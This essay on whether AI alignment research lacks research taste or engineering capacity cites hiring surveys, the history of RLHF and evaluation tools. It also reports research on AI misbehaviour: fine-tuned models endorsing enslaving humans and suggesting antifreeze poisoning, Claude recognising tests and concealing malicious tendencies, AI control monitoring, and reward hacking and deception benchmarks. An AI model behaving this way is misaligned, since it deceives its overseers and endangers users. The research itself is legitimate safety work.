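Google has to produce a single set of model weights, the numbers that determine how Gemini behaves, and run it on a single serving system. The result has to follow instructions, behave safely, respond quickly, work in many languages and meet perhaps a hundred such requirements in all. A change that helps with one requirement can unexpectedly affect others. Suppose a team trains the model on a few thousand examples of refusing to help with cyberattacks. The model now refuses more reliably, but it also refuses to tell a student how a firewall works,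 and its Portuguese has got worse for no obvious reason. The team has to find out why, adjust the examples and test everything again.

Shah gave no probabilities, but an invented example shows how quickly the difficulty grows. If a change has an independent 1% chance of damaging each of a hundred requirements, the chance that it damages none of them is only about 37%. If the company makes five such changes at once, the chance of no damage falls below 1%, and engineers must also work out which change did the damage. This is why Shah says the company could do many things to improve safety but can do only a few at a time.

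Filters outside the model are relatively easy to use. They can block particular prompts or problems, and engineers can update them without changing the weights. An idea that involves both reading the model's internal activity and changing the software around it is much harder to use, because several teams have to cooperate. Shah advises outside researchers to check how much computing power and delay their solution would add.

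Over the previous year or two, his team had come to need more people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it" and fewer who want to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. This meant more software engineering relative to machine-learning research.

Shah still values research taste and conceptual ability. People who implement a safety measure have to build good tests of whether it works and avoid tuning it so closely to those tests that it fails elsewhere. They also need judgement to interpret the results. If each of a hundred tests gives a false alarm 5% of the time, a harmless change will set off about five, and somebody has to decide which alarms to investigate. So Shah's account is good evidence that his team isn't short of problems to work on, but it doesn't show that the team has all the taste, in Nanda's sense, that it needs.

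Whether a team knows what it needs to do also depends on what it thinks the problem is. Shah finds catastrophic misalignment plausible, but no argument has convinced him to expect it by default. He thinks researchers can make progress by looking at what is going wrong now, forecasting what will go wrong in the next few models, and doing fairly normal machine-learning research to fix it. Someone who expects a sharp left turn, as Nate Soares does, will suspect that much of the team's backlog addresses the wrong problems.

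The interview also describes an idea that seemed good until people turned against it. Two or three years earlier, Shah says, people were keen to add alignment papers and forum posts to models' training data, so that the models would be better at helping with alignment research. Opinion is now closer to the opposite, because a model might learn from such text to play the part of a malicious AI, or learn in detail about the safeguards it would have to get around. Shah told Wiblin this story to explain why AI companies shouldn't make binding commitments, but it is also a case where excellent implementers could have efficiently carried out the wrong idea.

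When Wiblin asked which outside research had been most useful to Google DeepMind, Shah chose Redwood Research's work on AI control, which aims to prevent AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. Shah's team had plenty of ideas of its own and had always planned to monitor its models. But Redwood gave it a way to evaluate how well the monitoring works, and in particular a distinction between models that people can trust to do the monitoring and models they can't.

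The team's hiring has been more mixed than the interview might suggest. In an earlier hiring post, Google DeepMind said the first batch of hires would lean towards engineers and that it expected later hiring to be more evenly split. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) say there is no one type of person they want. They treat the job as a single role, though some hires will be more like research engineers and others more like scientists.

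### The two MATS studies

Andy Jones and Shah were talking mainly about their own employers, but MATS, the training programme for alignment researchers, has twice asked people across the field what they need. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Carson Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. John Teichman did another 23 interviews for MATS in the last quarter of 2025, mostly with team and programme leads, founders and hiring managers. The first study covered technical safety work, and the second added a smaller number of interviews about governance.

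The 2024 study sorts people into three types. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments and create new agendas, such as Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger. Iterators are strong experimenters who learn quickly from each result and decide what to run next. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but are at their best managing people and projects or communicating. The demand for each type varied with the kind of organisation:

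| Where people work | Most wanted in 2024 | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The companies' safety teams had a large backlog of experiments, as well as questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Most small organisations had formed around one Connector's vision and had very little need for another. One interviewee, asked whether their organisation could use another person with big ideas, replied, "The ideas would have to be really good". Academics also wanted Iterators most, but they rated Connectors more highly than the companies or small organisations did.

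This is weaker evidence that engineers are scarce than it appears, because an Iterator is more than an engineer. yams and colleagues list machine-learning engineers separately, and their examples of Iterators include Nanda and Chris Olah, who have both written at length about research taste. The small organisations preferred Iterators to machine-learning engineers. On the podcast *Into AI Safety*, Jacob Haimes told Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, about a friend's worry that the field was training paralegals when it needed lawyers. Kidd replied that an Iterator has strong research taste and uses it within an existing line of research, as he had done as a doctoral student in quantum physics.

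That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the demand for Iterators evidence that the organisations wanted engineering skill combined with taste in the broad sense, and had much less need for people to choose whole agendas. They don't always get that combination. Haimes had come across one or two MATS alumni who had very good technical skills but weren't rigorous enough at forming and testing hypotheses.

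By late 2025, technical organisations still strongly preferred Iterators, but most of those MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more of the daily experimental work. MATS described research taste, meaning the ability to find promising directions, scope projects sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance, as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. It added that training people to set agendas may help the field more than training more people to work on existing ones, even though employers mostly ask for the latter. In a discussion of the findings, someone from MATS said that laboratories now want a mix of Connector and Iterator, or at least "Iterators with extreme research taste".

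The 2025 study supports part of Shah's account. At the leading AI companies, research and implementation have become separate roles. Implementing a safety measure takes senior software engineering skills, and people can't learn the work outside such a company. But the companies mostly fill these roles from their existing engineering staff, so a shortage of implementers on a safety team may partly reflect where executives choose to put their engineers. MATS also found that some larger organisations clearly had the capacity to grow but couldn't because of internal headcount limits, so another excellent applicant of any kind would have made no difference to them.

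Neither study reports how many people gave each answer, so readers can't tell whether "most" organisations means six out of ten or fourteen out of fifteen. Interviewees in the first study were promised anonymity, and the second study doesn't identify its interviewees, so readers can't know how much the two groups overlap. Some of the apparent change between 2024 and 2025 could come from asking different people. MATS chose the organisations for the second study from its own knowledge of the field and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions.

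The forecast about Connectors deserves particular caution because people interviewed in 2024 disagreed about future needs, and MATS hasn't formally checked how well the earlier study held up. But MATS mostly trains Iterators, so it has no obvious interest in reporting that Connectors will soon be more valuable.

### What hiring demand shows

One reader of the 2024 study objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. A company with a CEO and forty vacancies won't want another CEO, even if the economy has too few people who could start good companies. Similarly, the founder of a small safety organisation already has an agenda and hires people to carry it out. So even if the field badly needs ten new agendas, no employer will advertise for people who could create them.

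Both sides should expect organisations to ask mainly for Iterators. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that agenda-setters are the field's bottleneck. This person also thinks there is a 90% chance that organisations would ask mainly for Iterators if that is true, and a 95% chance if it is false. Learning that organisations do ask mainly for Iterators should then lower the person's estimate only from 50% to about 49%.

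The relative numbers aren't very informative either. In a reply to a comment, one of the people behind the 2024 study said that many interviewees had asked for about 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers and one or two Connectors. These figures count jobs and don't measure how much each person would add. A restaurant owner who wants twelve waiters and one chef may still lose more by failing to find the chef. The same person guessed that a team of five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector would get more done in interpretability than 30 Iterators. The guess isn't backed by data, but if it is even roughly right, an organisation that kept hiring only Iterators would eventually get little from each new one.

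The demand for Iterators counts against any claim that the field already has more of them than it can use. The person who made that guess thought each agenda could probably absorb more than a hundred if it had enough managers and money. A commenter who works on interpretability at Anthropic thought the study had understated the importance of research engineers, because the team's recent work would have been impossible without people to solve some very hard engineering problems.

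Funders' views are somewhat better evidence here than employers', because funders can pay for a new agenda without having one of their own. Funders of independent researchers told yams and colleagues that they had plenty of talented applicants. They wanted more proposals within a few existing promising directions and fewer speculative new agendas. The study concluded that the field may be attracting too many inexperienced Connectors.

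Such an excess could exist alongside a shortage of good Connectors. If few people can set a worthwhile agenda but many would like to, funders will receive a lot of bad proposals and come to prefer familiar ones. They would also prefer familiar proposals if John Wentworth is right that funders reward work with visible results. Or the funders may have been correct that the existing directions were better. The interviews don't show which of these explanations is right.

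The finding that taste is elusive shows that taste is hard to produce, but a skill can be rare without being what limits an organisation's output.

Job advertisements are even harder to interpret than interviews. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight safety organisations on one day in June 2026, excluding the leading AI companies. Of these, 46% had an explicitly senior title and only 6% were open to people early in their careers. According to the page, advertisements don't measure the field's true need, because organisations fill many senior posts through personal contacts. A senior title also doesn't show whether the employer wants someone who can choose problems or an experienced engineer.

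### Mentors, managers and founders

Organisations may prefer senior people because they have nobody free to supervise beginners. Some people conclude from this that supervision is scarcer than either taste or engineering. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts on the field's hiring, says that plenty of young researchers are arriving but too few senior ones are available to mentor them. MATS found the same in 2025. A senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors well, even if there is money to pay more of them. Organisations therefore prefer people who can work almost alone, and beginners struggle to get the experience that would make them senior.

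A good mentor supplies both time and judgement. If the field lacks mentors with enough time, organisations can give their administrative work to someone else. Google DeepMind, for example, has people managers who are separate from its research leads. But if the field lacks people whose judgement is worth learning from, the mentor shortage is largely a shortage of taste, and hiring people managers won't solve it.

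Figures from MATS suggest the problem may be narrower than a general lack of mentors. Kidd told Haimes that 275 people had applied to mentor in the next summer programme and that MATS had to reject about 80% of them. He also said at least a hundred of the mentors it has turned away were above its standard of excellence, and that he passes their names to other programmes. The field seems to have a fair number of people who are able and willing to supervise a project for a few months, but it may have far fewer who can take on a junior colleague at their own organisation for several years.

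The case for managers is strongest at growing organisations. Anthropic's interpretability team said in April 2024 that managers were its most important hires and that a lack of them was likely to limit its growth. By one rough estimate in the discussion of the 2024 study, a manager lets an organisation take on five to ten more Iterators and is responsible for about half of what they produce. That makes a manager worth 2.5 to 5 Iterators, if the organisation can find enough Iterators to hire.

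yams and colleagues had begun their study partly to investigate a common claim that the field's main bottleneck is research leadership. They found it "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". It applied mostly to medium-sized organisations whose leaders had run out of time, and even there, skill with people was often more useful than insight into research strategy. Several interviewees at growing organisations said that people with strong vision and taste seemed to be worse at compromise. Their existing leaders could supply the vision, so they looked for people who would cooperate. This is some of the most direct evidence in either study against the idea that every organisation is short of taste.

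But managers should be easier to find than Connectors. According to the same study, people with management skills are in good supply outside AI safety, and organisations often hire them with little previous knowledge of the field. An organisation could therefore lack managers most and still be able to fill that gap fastest. Kidd, however, wants managers with enough technical experience to understand the research, and he thinks the field has no good way of training them yet. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* recommends that even people well suited to technical or policy work consider jobs that help the field grow, including managing researchers.

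Kidd makes the case for founders in *AI safety undervalues founders*. He acknowledges a conflict of interest as a founder, and calls the piece a lot of hot takes with less support than he would like. He says that applicants to mentor at MATS are increasing by 50% a year and applicants to participate even faster, while the number of people working in research grows by only 25%. At 25% a year, the field would be about six times its present size in eight years. Kidd wants it to be 10 to 100 times as large by then, which would take growth of about 33% to 78% a year. He thinks this requires new organisations and training programmes, and that the field discourages people from starting them by giving researchers more status.

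He also doubts that ideas are the bottleneck, since the people running laboratories tell him that they have more ideas than they can carry out. Even if ideas were the bottleneck, he argues, the field should hold contests for new ones, set up programmes to develop agendas, and reach out to the many clever people who don't yet work on AI safety, and somebody would have to found and run these efforts. When people tell him that every current idea is hopeless and that the field needs radically new ones, he asks how they would recognise a good one.

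One critic replied in the comments that the best organisations came from people who, while running them, wrote a lot and came to understand the problems well. The critic added that someone who only wanted the field to grow could join Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can absorb many people. The critic expected that encouraging young people to found safety organisations would mostly produce companies selling vaguely safety-related training environments to the big AI laboratories. Kidd answered that he knew of only two such companies with roots in AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote AI safety. The critic replied that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within a year or two.

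They also disagreed about whether MATS had kept up its standards as it grew. Kidd said that it had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and that participants' measured technical ability had risen. The critic thought the typical participant had got worse, and claimed that half of them could barely explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence, which Kidd denied. The lower acceptance rate doesn't prove that standards held, because the rate also falls when more unsuitable people apply, and a coding test wouldn't show whether participants had chosen worthwhile problems. Kidd did say that a smaller share of participants now seem to be strong Connectors, though he thinks the total number has generally risen.

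A founder of a research organisation often needs much the same ability as a Connector, since most small organisations form around a single person's agenda. A shortage of such founders is therefore partly a shortage of people who choose problems well. Founders of training programmes need this ability less, but they still have to choose mentors, who largely determine what newcomers work on. Another commenter thought MATS had wrongly dropped almost all the mentors who worked on the real technical problems and replaced them with people working on easy but useless ones. Kidd relies on about 30 expert advisers to choose mentors, so the dispute is about whether those advisers can tell which problems matter.

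## What successes built on infrastructure show

Interviews and job advertisements record what organisations think they need. The field's past results are a separate source of evidence. Some of the most widely used ones took a great deal of engineering, which complicates the view that problem selection is the bottleneck.

### From backflips to InstructGPT

Training from human feedback is the best-known example. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody can write one down. A programmer would struggle to turn "do a backflip" into a formula for a simulated robot, but anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a system that learns from such choices:

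1. The system acts in a simulation, and software cuts its behaviour into clips of one or two seconds.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, which takes about three to five seconds.
3. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict which clips people pick.
4. The system trains to get as much predicted reward as it can, which produces new clips to judge.

The reward model gives each clip a score. If two clips score r₁ and r₂, the model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). Scores of 2 and 1 give about 73%, and equal scores give 50%. People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it a backflip.

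Learning from human ratings or comparisons wasn't a new idea. Christiano and colleagues cite more than a dozen earlier papers on it and took their basic approach from two of them. Those two dealt with much simpler problems, such as continuous tasks with four degrees of freedom, while the simulated robots in the later work had dozens. Christiano and colleagues describe their main contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning.

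Getting reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to work on language models took several more years, according to Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He first wrote about the approach in 2015, when most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many in alignment, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. At OpenAI in 2017 he considered using simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real people would make a more compelling demonstration. That summer he and Alec Radford tried the method on a pre-transformer language model, but the results didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first language-model project in 2019 after building a lot of infrastructure. Christiano had hoped to have a version working in the first half of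 2018, and says his timelines were about 2.5 times too optimistic.

The work led to InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues made by fine-tuning GPT-3 (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They hired 40 contractors to write good answers for the model to imitate, and then to rank the model's answers. They trained a reward model on the rankings and used reinforcement learning to train the model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They preferred the answers of a version as large as GPT-3 to the original's 85% of the time. The reinforcement learning for that version took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

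These figures measure which answers contractors liked, mostly on prompts from OpenAI's customers, not whether the model was safe. When people explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. But the project gave researchers a working way to train a language model on human judgement, and more ambitious proposals such as debate need the same infrastructure.

Christiano, with Amodei and Irving, chose the question years before anyone answered it. After 2015, another person with the same idea would have added little. The project needed better language models, which other people developed, and the infrastructure to train them on feedback.

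### Tools for other people's questions

Christiano and colleagues used a collection of Atari games and a physics simulator that other researchers had already built, and connected to both through OpenAI Gym, a shared interface for reinforcement learning.

Alignment researchers now have shared tools for testing language models too. The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect as free software in 2024. A user supplies the test questions, a procedure for putting them to a model and a rule for scoring the answers, and Inspect runs the test and keeps the records. Anthropic built Petri on Inspect and released it in 2025. A Petri user can describe a worry in a sentence or two, for example that a model might help an employee hide a fraud. One AI model acts out the situation with the model under test, and another scores the conversation.

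The people who build such tools mostly let users choose the research questions. Inspect is as useful to a researcher measuring the politeness of refusals as to one looking for hidden aims. This makes shared tools a strong example of the value of engineering, since their builders don't have to guess which question will matter. It also makes wide use a poor measure of success, because pointless tests count as use too.

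### Unspoken words in Claude

Some results also seem to depend on access to the most advanced models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that Anthropic's models are ready to put into words but haven't. A model's activations change from layer to layer, and only the last layer's translate directly into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, translates activations from earlier layers.

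The researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would alter the final activations at the current word and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer, because an effect in a single prompt might reflect that prompt more than the concept. To interpret a list of activations h, they compute softmax(W · norm(Jh)), where norm rescales the numbers and W is the model's final step, which gives every word in its vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring words are the ones that h tends to make the model output, now or later.

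In one example, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It wrote only the numbers, but the lens showed "halfway", "done", and words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". During safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional". When the researchers removed these signals, the model could reveal malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. They also report that "secretly" and "trick" appeared in a model disposed to write malicious code. The signals seem to contribute to the model's reasoning. Anthropic says that when its researchers blocked them, Claude still chatted normally but lost its more complex abilities.

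The lens requires access to a model's weights, but it doesn't need a frontier model or, unlike sparse autoencoders, a second network to be trained. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. An academic group could therefore have invented the lens, but only someone with Anthropic's access to Sonnet 4.5's weights could have found out what that model represents during a safety test.

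The question came partly from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, most of the brain's processing is unconscious, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many other processes can read. Anthropic writes in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that one version of this theory "inspired much of our work". Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind that version, write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the report changed partly in response to their queries while they were discussing it with Jack Lindsey. A question from another field seems to have transferred well here, although Neel Nanda thinks research taste from other fields often transfers badly. The result came out only in July 2026, so it is early to call it a success.

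### An accident with insecure code

One of the most widely followed recent findings required much less infrastructure. For *Emergent Misalignment*, first posted in February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without warning the user. As they expected, the model learned to write insecure code. It also said AI should enslave humans, and when one researcher complained of being tired of her husband, it suggested baking him muffins with antifreeze.

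Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the retrained models gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% on a larger set. GPT-4o without this training almost never did. Models trained to stop refusing harmful requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the retrained models, so the insecure code had an effect other than switching off refusals.

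Other groups quickly built on this result. OpenAI researchers reproduced it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found that training on incorrect advice in other subjects had a stronger effect. Slightly wrong answers caused a little more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. By June 2026, there was a whole literature of explanations and countermeasures, which *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes.

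Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident. They called it "a coincidental discovery" in their slides for a conference talk, and Jan Betley told Quanta the same. They had been studying whether models can describe behaviour they learned in training. Owain Evans, who leads the group, explained on the podcast AXRP (2025) that they had trained models to prefer risky gambles without using any word for risk. When they then asked the models to describe themselves, the models said they were bold.

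They trained the insecure-code models for the same project, to test whether the models could identify their code as unsafe. One model rated its code's security at 15 out of 100 and, when asked, its own alignment at 40. Evans told Quanta Magazine that this made them think the model might really be misaligned. Betley mentioned it to his wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, who suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. The model refused, but when they tried harmless questions instead, it gave the disturbing answers. In a comment quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, Betley also traces the models to the earlier project.

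Nobody chose this problem in the narrow sense of problem selection. Taste in Nanda's broad sense did matter, because a less curious team might have dismissed the score of 40 as noise or stopped when the model refused to explain napalm. But the team also had to be running the experiment to see the anomaly. Suppose one fine-tuning experiment in 200 contains an anomaly this important, and researchers notice one such anomaly in five. A field that runs 1,000 experiments will find one on average. Doubling either the number of experiments or the chance of noticing would raise that average to two, so the story fits either recommendation equally well.

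Betley's team could run its experiment cheaply because other people had already built most of what it needed. OpenAI had developed GPT-4o and sold outsiders the ability to fine-tune it, and the team adapted the insecure code from data that Evan Hubinger and colleagues had used in 2024.

### Somebody chose what to build

People who think problem selection is the bottleneck have several replies to these cases. The most natural is that somebody with good taste told the engineers what to build.

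This reply fits training from human feedback fairly well. Christiano publicly backed the approach in 2015, when most people he talked to thought it wouldn't work, and by his account he was right. But the earlier papers on human ratings show that many people already thought the general question was worth asking. The OpenAI project stood out partly because its researchers judged that the question mattered for alignment, and partly because they could make the method work on hard tasks. The reply also fits the Jacobian lens, if neuroscientists count as people with taste. It fits emergent misalignment badly, because the researchers had chosen a different question.

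The reply becomes unfalsifiable if the only evidence of someone's taste is that their project succeeded. Somebody chooses every project, so each success would confirm that taste is what matters, and each failure would only show that the person who chose it lacked taste. A similar problem arises if "choosing what to build" includes every good decision engineers make along the way, because almost none of their work would then count as engineering.

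To make their claim testable, people who think research taste is scarcer than engineering would have to say who has good taste before the results come in, and then count the failures as well as the successes. Christiano's early essay meets the first requirement, but nobody has counted how many other approaches respected researchers backed in 2015. A fair count for later years would have to include sparse autoencoders. Defenders of the claim would also need to compare people who had the same idea but different resources. If ten groups have the same idea and only the one with good engineers makes it work, engineering was the scarcer input, even if the idea was brilliant.

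### The wrong target

A harsher reply is that training from human feedback succeeded at the wrong thing. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo argues that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did a great deal to advance AI capabilities over the last decade while calling their work alignment. Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, includes himself in the criticism.

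According to Ngo, researchers justified work on human feedback as a first step towards scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't judge unaided. Christiano, Irving and Jan Leike had each proposed a version. Ngo thinks the engineering soon lost its connection to these proposals, and writes of the promised next step that "to a first approximation, this next thing never came". He considers the resulting papers impressive as engineering, but thinks a far-sighted person trying to maximise capabilities would have done much the same work. ChatGPT was then built with ideas and techniques from InstructGPT, and its launch brought many billions of dollars into AI.

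In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argues that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have implemented the basic solutions. Every more sophisticated method he wanted to try also involved learning from expensive human feedback, so he had to get that working first. He says people should still justify such research by showing that it addresses an important failure. He also thinks RLHF research had little effect on the speed of AI progress. His "wild guess" is that his work from 2017 to 2020 put him among the hundred people who accelerated AI most, but not the top ten, and may have brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

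Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments. He thought ChatGPT's effect was comparable to investing about $10 billion in AI capabilities, and attributed most of that effect to human feedback. Christiano replied that ChatGPT became popular mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, at a time when few people had noticed how good language models had become. He thought a version trained only to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect.

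Against this, Ngo cites the finding about the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and adds that the larger model had received supervised fine-tuning on good answers. But Ouyang and colleagues compared the small model with GPT-3 itself, which hadn't, so the result doesn't show how much human feedback adds to imitation. A better figure for Ngo's purpose is that people preferred InstructGPT to a baseline trained by imitation about 73% of the time. This is a substantial improvement, but it doesn't settle whether the public would have ignored a ChatGPT trained without human feedback.

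Christiano's defence complicates the reply that somebody with taste chose what to build. He says that as human feedback became more valuable, it also became more certain that other people would have developed it. The discussion under his essay names John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, as an obvious candidate. If so, the project did little harm by speeding up AI development, but the choice to pursue it wasn't rare either, at least by the end. Somebody with scarce judgement might have done more good by leaving the method to Schulman and working on the problems it wouldn't solve. Christiano would presumably answer that he couldn't have studied those problems properly without the method.

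Christiano also thinks that avoiding human feedback would have made people underestimate AI for longer, so that progress would have been slower at first and then dangerously abrupt. Ngo replies that people could defend speeding up almost anything this way, as long as they assume that something else will limit progress later. He isn't confident that accelerating AI was bad for the world. He is more confident that people who regularly achieve the opposite of their stated aims, a pattern he calls pessimization, shouldn't be trusted with power. *"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure* objects that ordinary causes explain most such cases, at least among activist movements, and that it is better to study those causes directly.

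Even if Ngo is right about the target, his account doesn't show that the field had too few people with taste. Christiano, Irving and Leike were among its most respected judges of what to work on. Ngo blames motivated reasoning, the attraction of money and prestige, and a reluctance to criticise powerful people. More researchers with the same incentives might have made the same choice. One commenter said that in early 2023 his group discussed several promising ways to make language models more capable and deliberately didn't publish them. The group got no credit for this, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. If that is typical, the field loses some of its good judgement the same way it loses John Wentworth's Alice.

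The criticism that research aimed at the wrong target is also hard to apply to the other cases. Emergent misalignment is a warning about how training can go wrong, and the Jacobian lens helps people check for things a model leaves out of its output. The lens could also help companies build better products, since the same paper includes a new way to train models, but so could almost any method for understanding AI.

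### Better tools and better choices

A more conciliatory reply is that good tools increase the value of good judgement. If a test that used to take two months takes two days, a researcher can run thirty times as many, and someone who knows which ones to run becomes much more useful. This agrees with the square-root model, but in that model more agenda-setters also raise the value of an extra engineer, so a funder can't use the argument to decide which to hire.

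Tools can also replace judgement. Suppose only one of ten candidate questions is any good. An expert's first choice is right half the time, and a novice picks at random. If each can test only one question, the expert finds the good one 50% of the time and the novice 10%. If each can test five, and the expert's other guesses are no better than random, the expert's chance is about 72% and the novice's is 50%. If each can test all ten, the expert has no advantage.

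This works only when people can list the candidates and recognise a good result. Readers didn't need much taste to see that something had gone wrong in the answer about antifreeze. But if the question is whether a method will still work on a system much more capable than people, running ten experiments at once may just produce ten results that nobody knows how to interpret. Expert judgement would still be valuable there, and better tools might well make it more valuable.

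Proponents can also concede that some problems are plainly engineering and limit their claim to the rest, which seems right. Getting human feedback to work on large language models was an engineering problem by 2018, and building a framework like Inspect is one too.

It is hard to know in advance which problems belong in which group. In 2015 most researchers thought human feedback was impractical, and it came to look like routine engineering only after some people had done it. If proponents reclassify every problem as engineering once engineers have solved it, taste will always be the bottleneck for whatever is left. To avoid this, they would have to say now which problems they think no amount of engineering will solve.

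### Can engineering produce taste?

The best rejoinder to all four replies, which treat taste and engineering as separate, is that engineering may be one of the main ways to produce taste. People learn taste from feedback, and infrastructure makes feedback faster. The researcher who needed about 65 years to show that she chose problems better than chance would need less than seven years if better tools let her complete 30 smaller projects a year instead of three.

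Christiano says that researchers learn to put ideas into practice by doing it, and that finding out whether human feedback has fundamental difficulties is a good way to decide what to study next. His example is his long disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who often dismisses plans as too complicated to work. Christiano thinks that judgement is out of touch with the experience of getting complicated things to work, which people can do in small steps.

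Ngo's history contains some support for this, although he tells it for another purpose. He says that DeepMind's most senior people were scientists with strong views about which algorithms would matter, so the company paid little attention to the first GPT models, which depended more on engineering. When a DeepMind team used human feedback to train a chatbot called Sparrow, the company's head, Demis Hassabis, expected it to fail because the method seemed too easy. The team tried it anyway and it worked, so engineers corrected a distinguished scientist's mistaken taste by building the system.

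Evans's group may be another example. It had spent a long time asking retrained models about themselves before it trained any on insecure code, and Evans told AXRP that setting up such experiments was a lot of work. That experience probably helped the group see that an alignment score of 40 was worth pursuing. There is some evidence on the other side, since the code data had been available for about a year and many people had the engineering skill to use it this way, but apparently nobody else had thought to.

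People also learn from fast feedback only about what it measures, as happened with reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their approach, which gives a clear signal about what works on current models but doesn't directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman ones. Someone who spent five years on such projects would probably become very good at choosing experiments that make a chatbot more helpful, but it is less clear that she would get better at telling which of today's questions will matter for a system that can deceive her.

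The claim that engineering produces taste is most plausible for taste in Nanda's broad sense. It is weaker for problem selection, which is what the field is supposed to lack, but it still affects whom to hire. If even one engineer in ten learns to choose good problems, a laboratory that hires fifty engineers will gain five people who can set an agenda. Engineers are unlikely to learn this if they only speed up other people's training runs and never find out whether the results mattered.

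## What happened when engineering became cheap

Before February 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code that Anthropic's staff added to its codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic's own figure in *When AI builds itself*. Coding agents have created a rough natural experiment by making engineering, one of the two disputed inputs, much easier in little more than a year.

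If engineering was the bottleneck, useful alignment findings should have risen steeply as engineering took less work, whereas if it was problem selection, experiments should have multiplied much faster than useful findings.

These predictions differ only in degree. Suppose agents give the field eight times as much engineering, and experiments increase in proportion, while the number of agenda-setters stays the same. In the earlier square-root formula, where the two inputs have equal weight, useful output rises 2.8 times. It rises 5.3 times if engineering has four times the weight of agenda-setting, and only 1.5 times if the weights are reversed. Findings grow more slowly than experiments in all three cases, so only a large gap between them would show that the field lacked good questions.

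The field had no control group working without coding agents, and other things also changed over the same period. Laboratories had more compute and the field had more staff, so findings would probably have increased without agents. Researchers also had better models to study, and a model that can recognise a test gives them things to discover that a weaker one doesn't. These changes could make easier engineering look more productive than it was. On the other hand, people may take years to recognise a useful finding, so a count made in 2026 would miss some. Agents may also have helped people choose problems, in which case both engineering and problem selection became easier.

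A few studies avoid some of these difficulties by giving agents a research task and comparing their work with that of people.

### Ten failures with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked whether agents could find ways to train bad behaviour out of small language models. They chose ten kinds:

- agreeing with a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy)
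- complying with jailbreaks
- obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection)
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support (hallucination)
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants (reward hacking)
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They started from a literature survey written by other agents, and could see what the rest of their group had tried. An agent would propose a training method, write it up as a short paper before seeing any results, and then get about 30 minutes on one GPU to train the model. Before training, another copy of Claude checked the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

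Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, Chen and colleagues measured what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. A model that went from 40% to 70%, for example, closed half the gap. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks gets 43%, and a method that makes no improvement on even one benchmark gets zero. They also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

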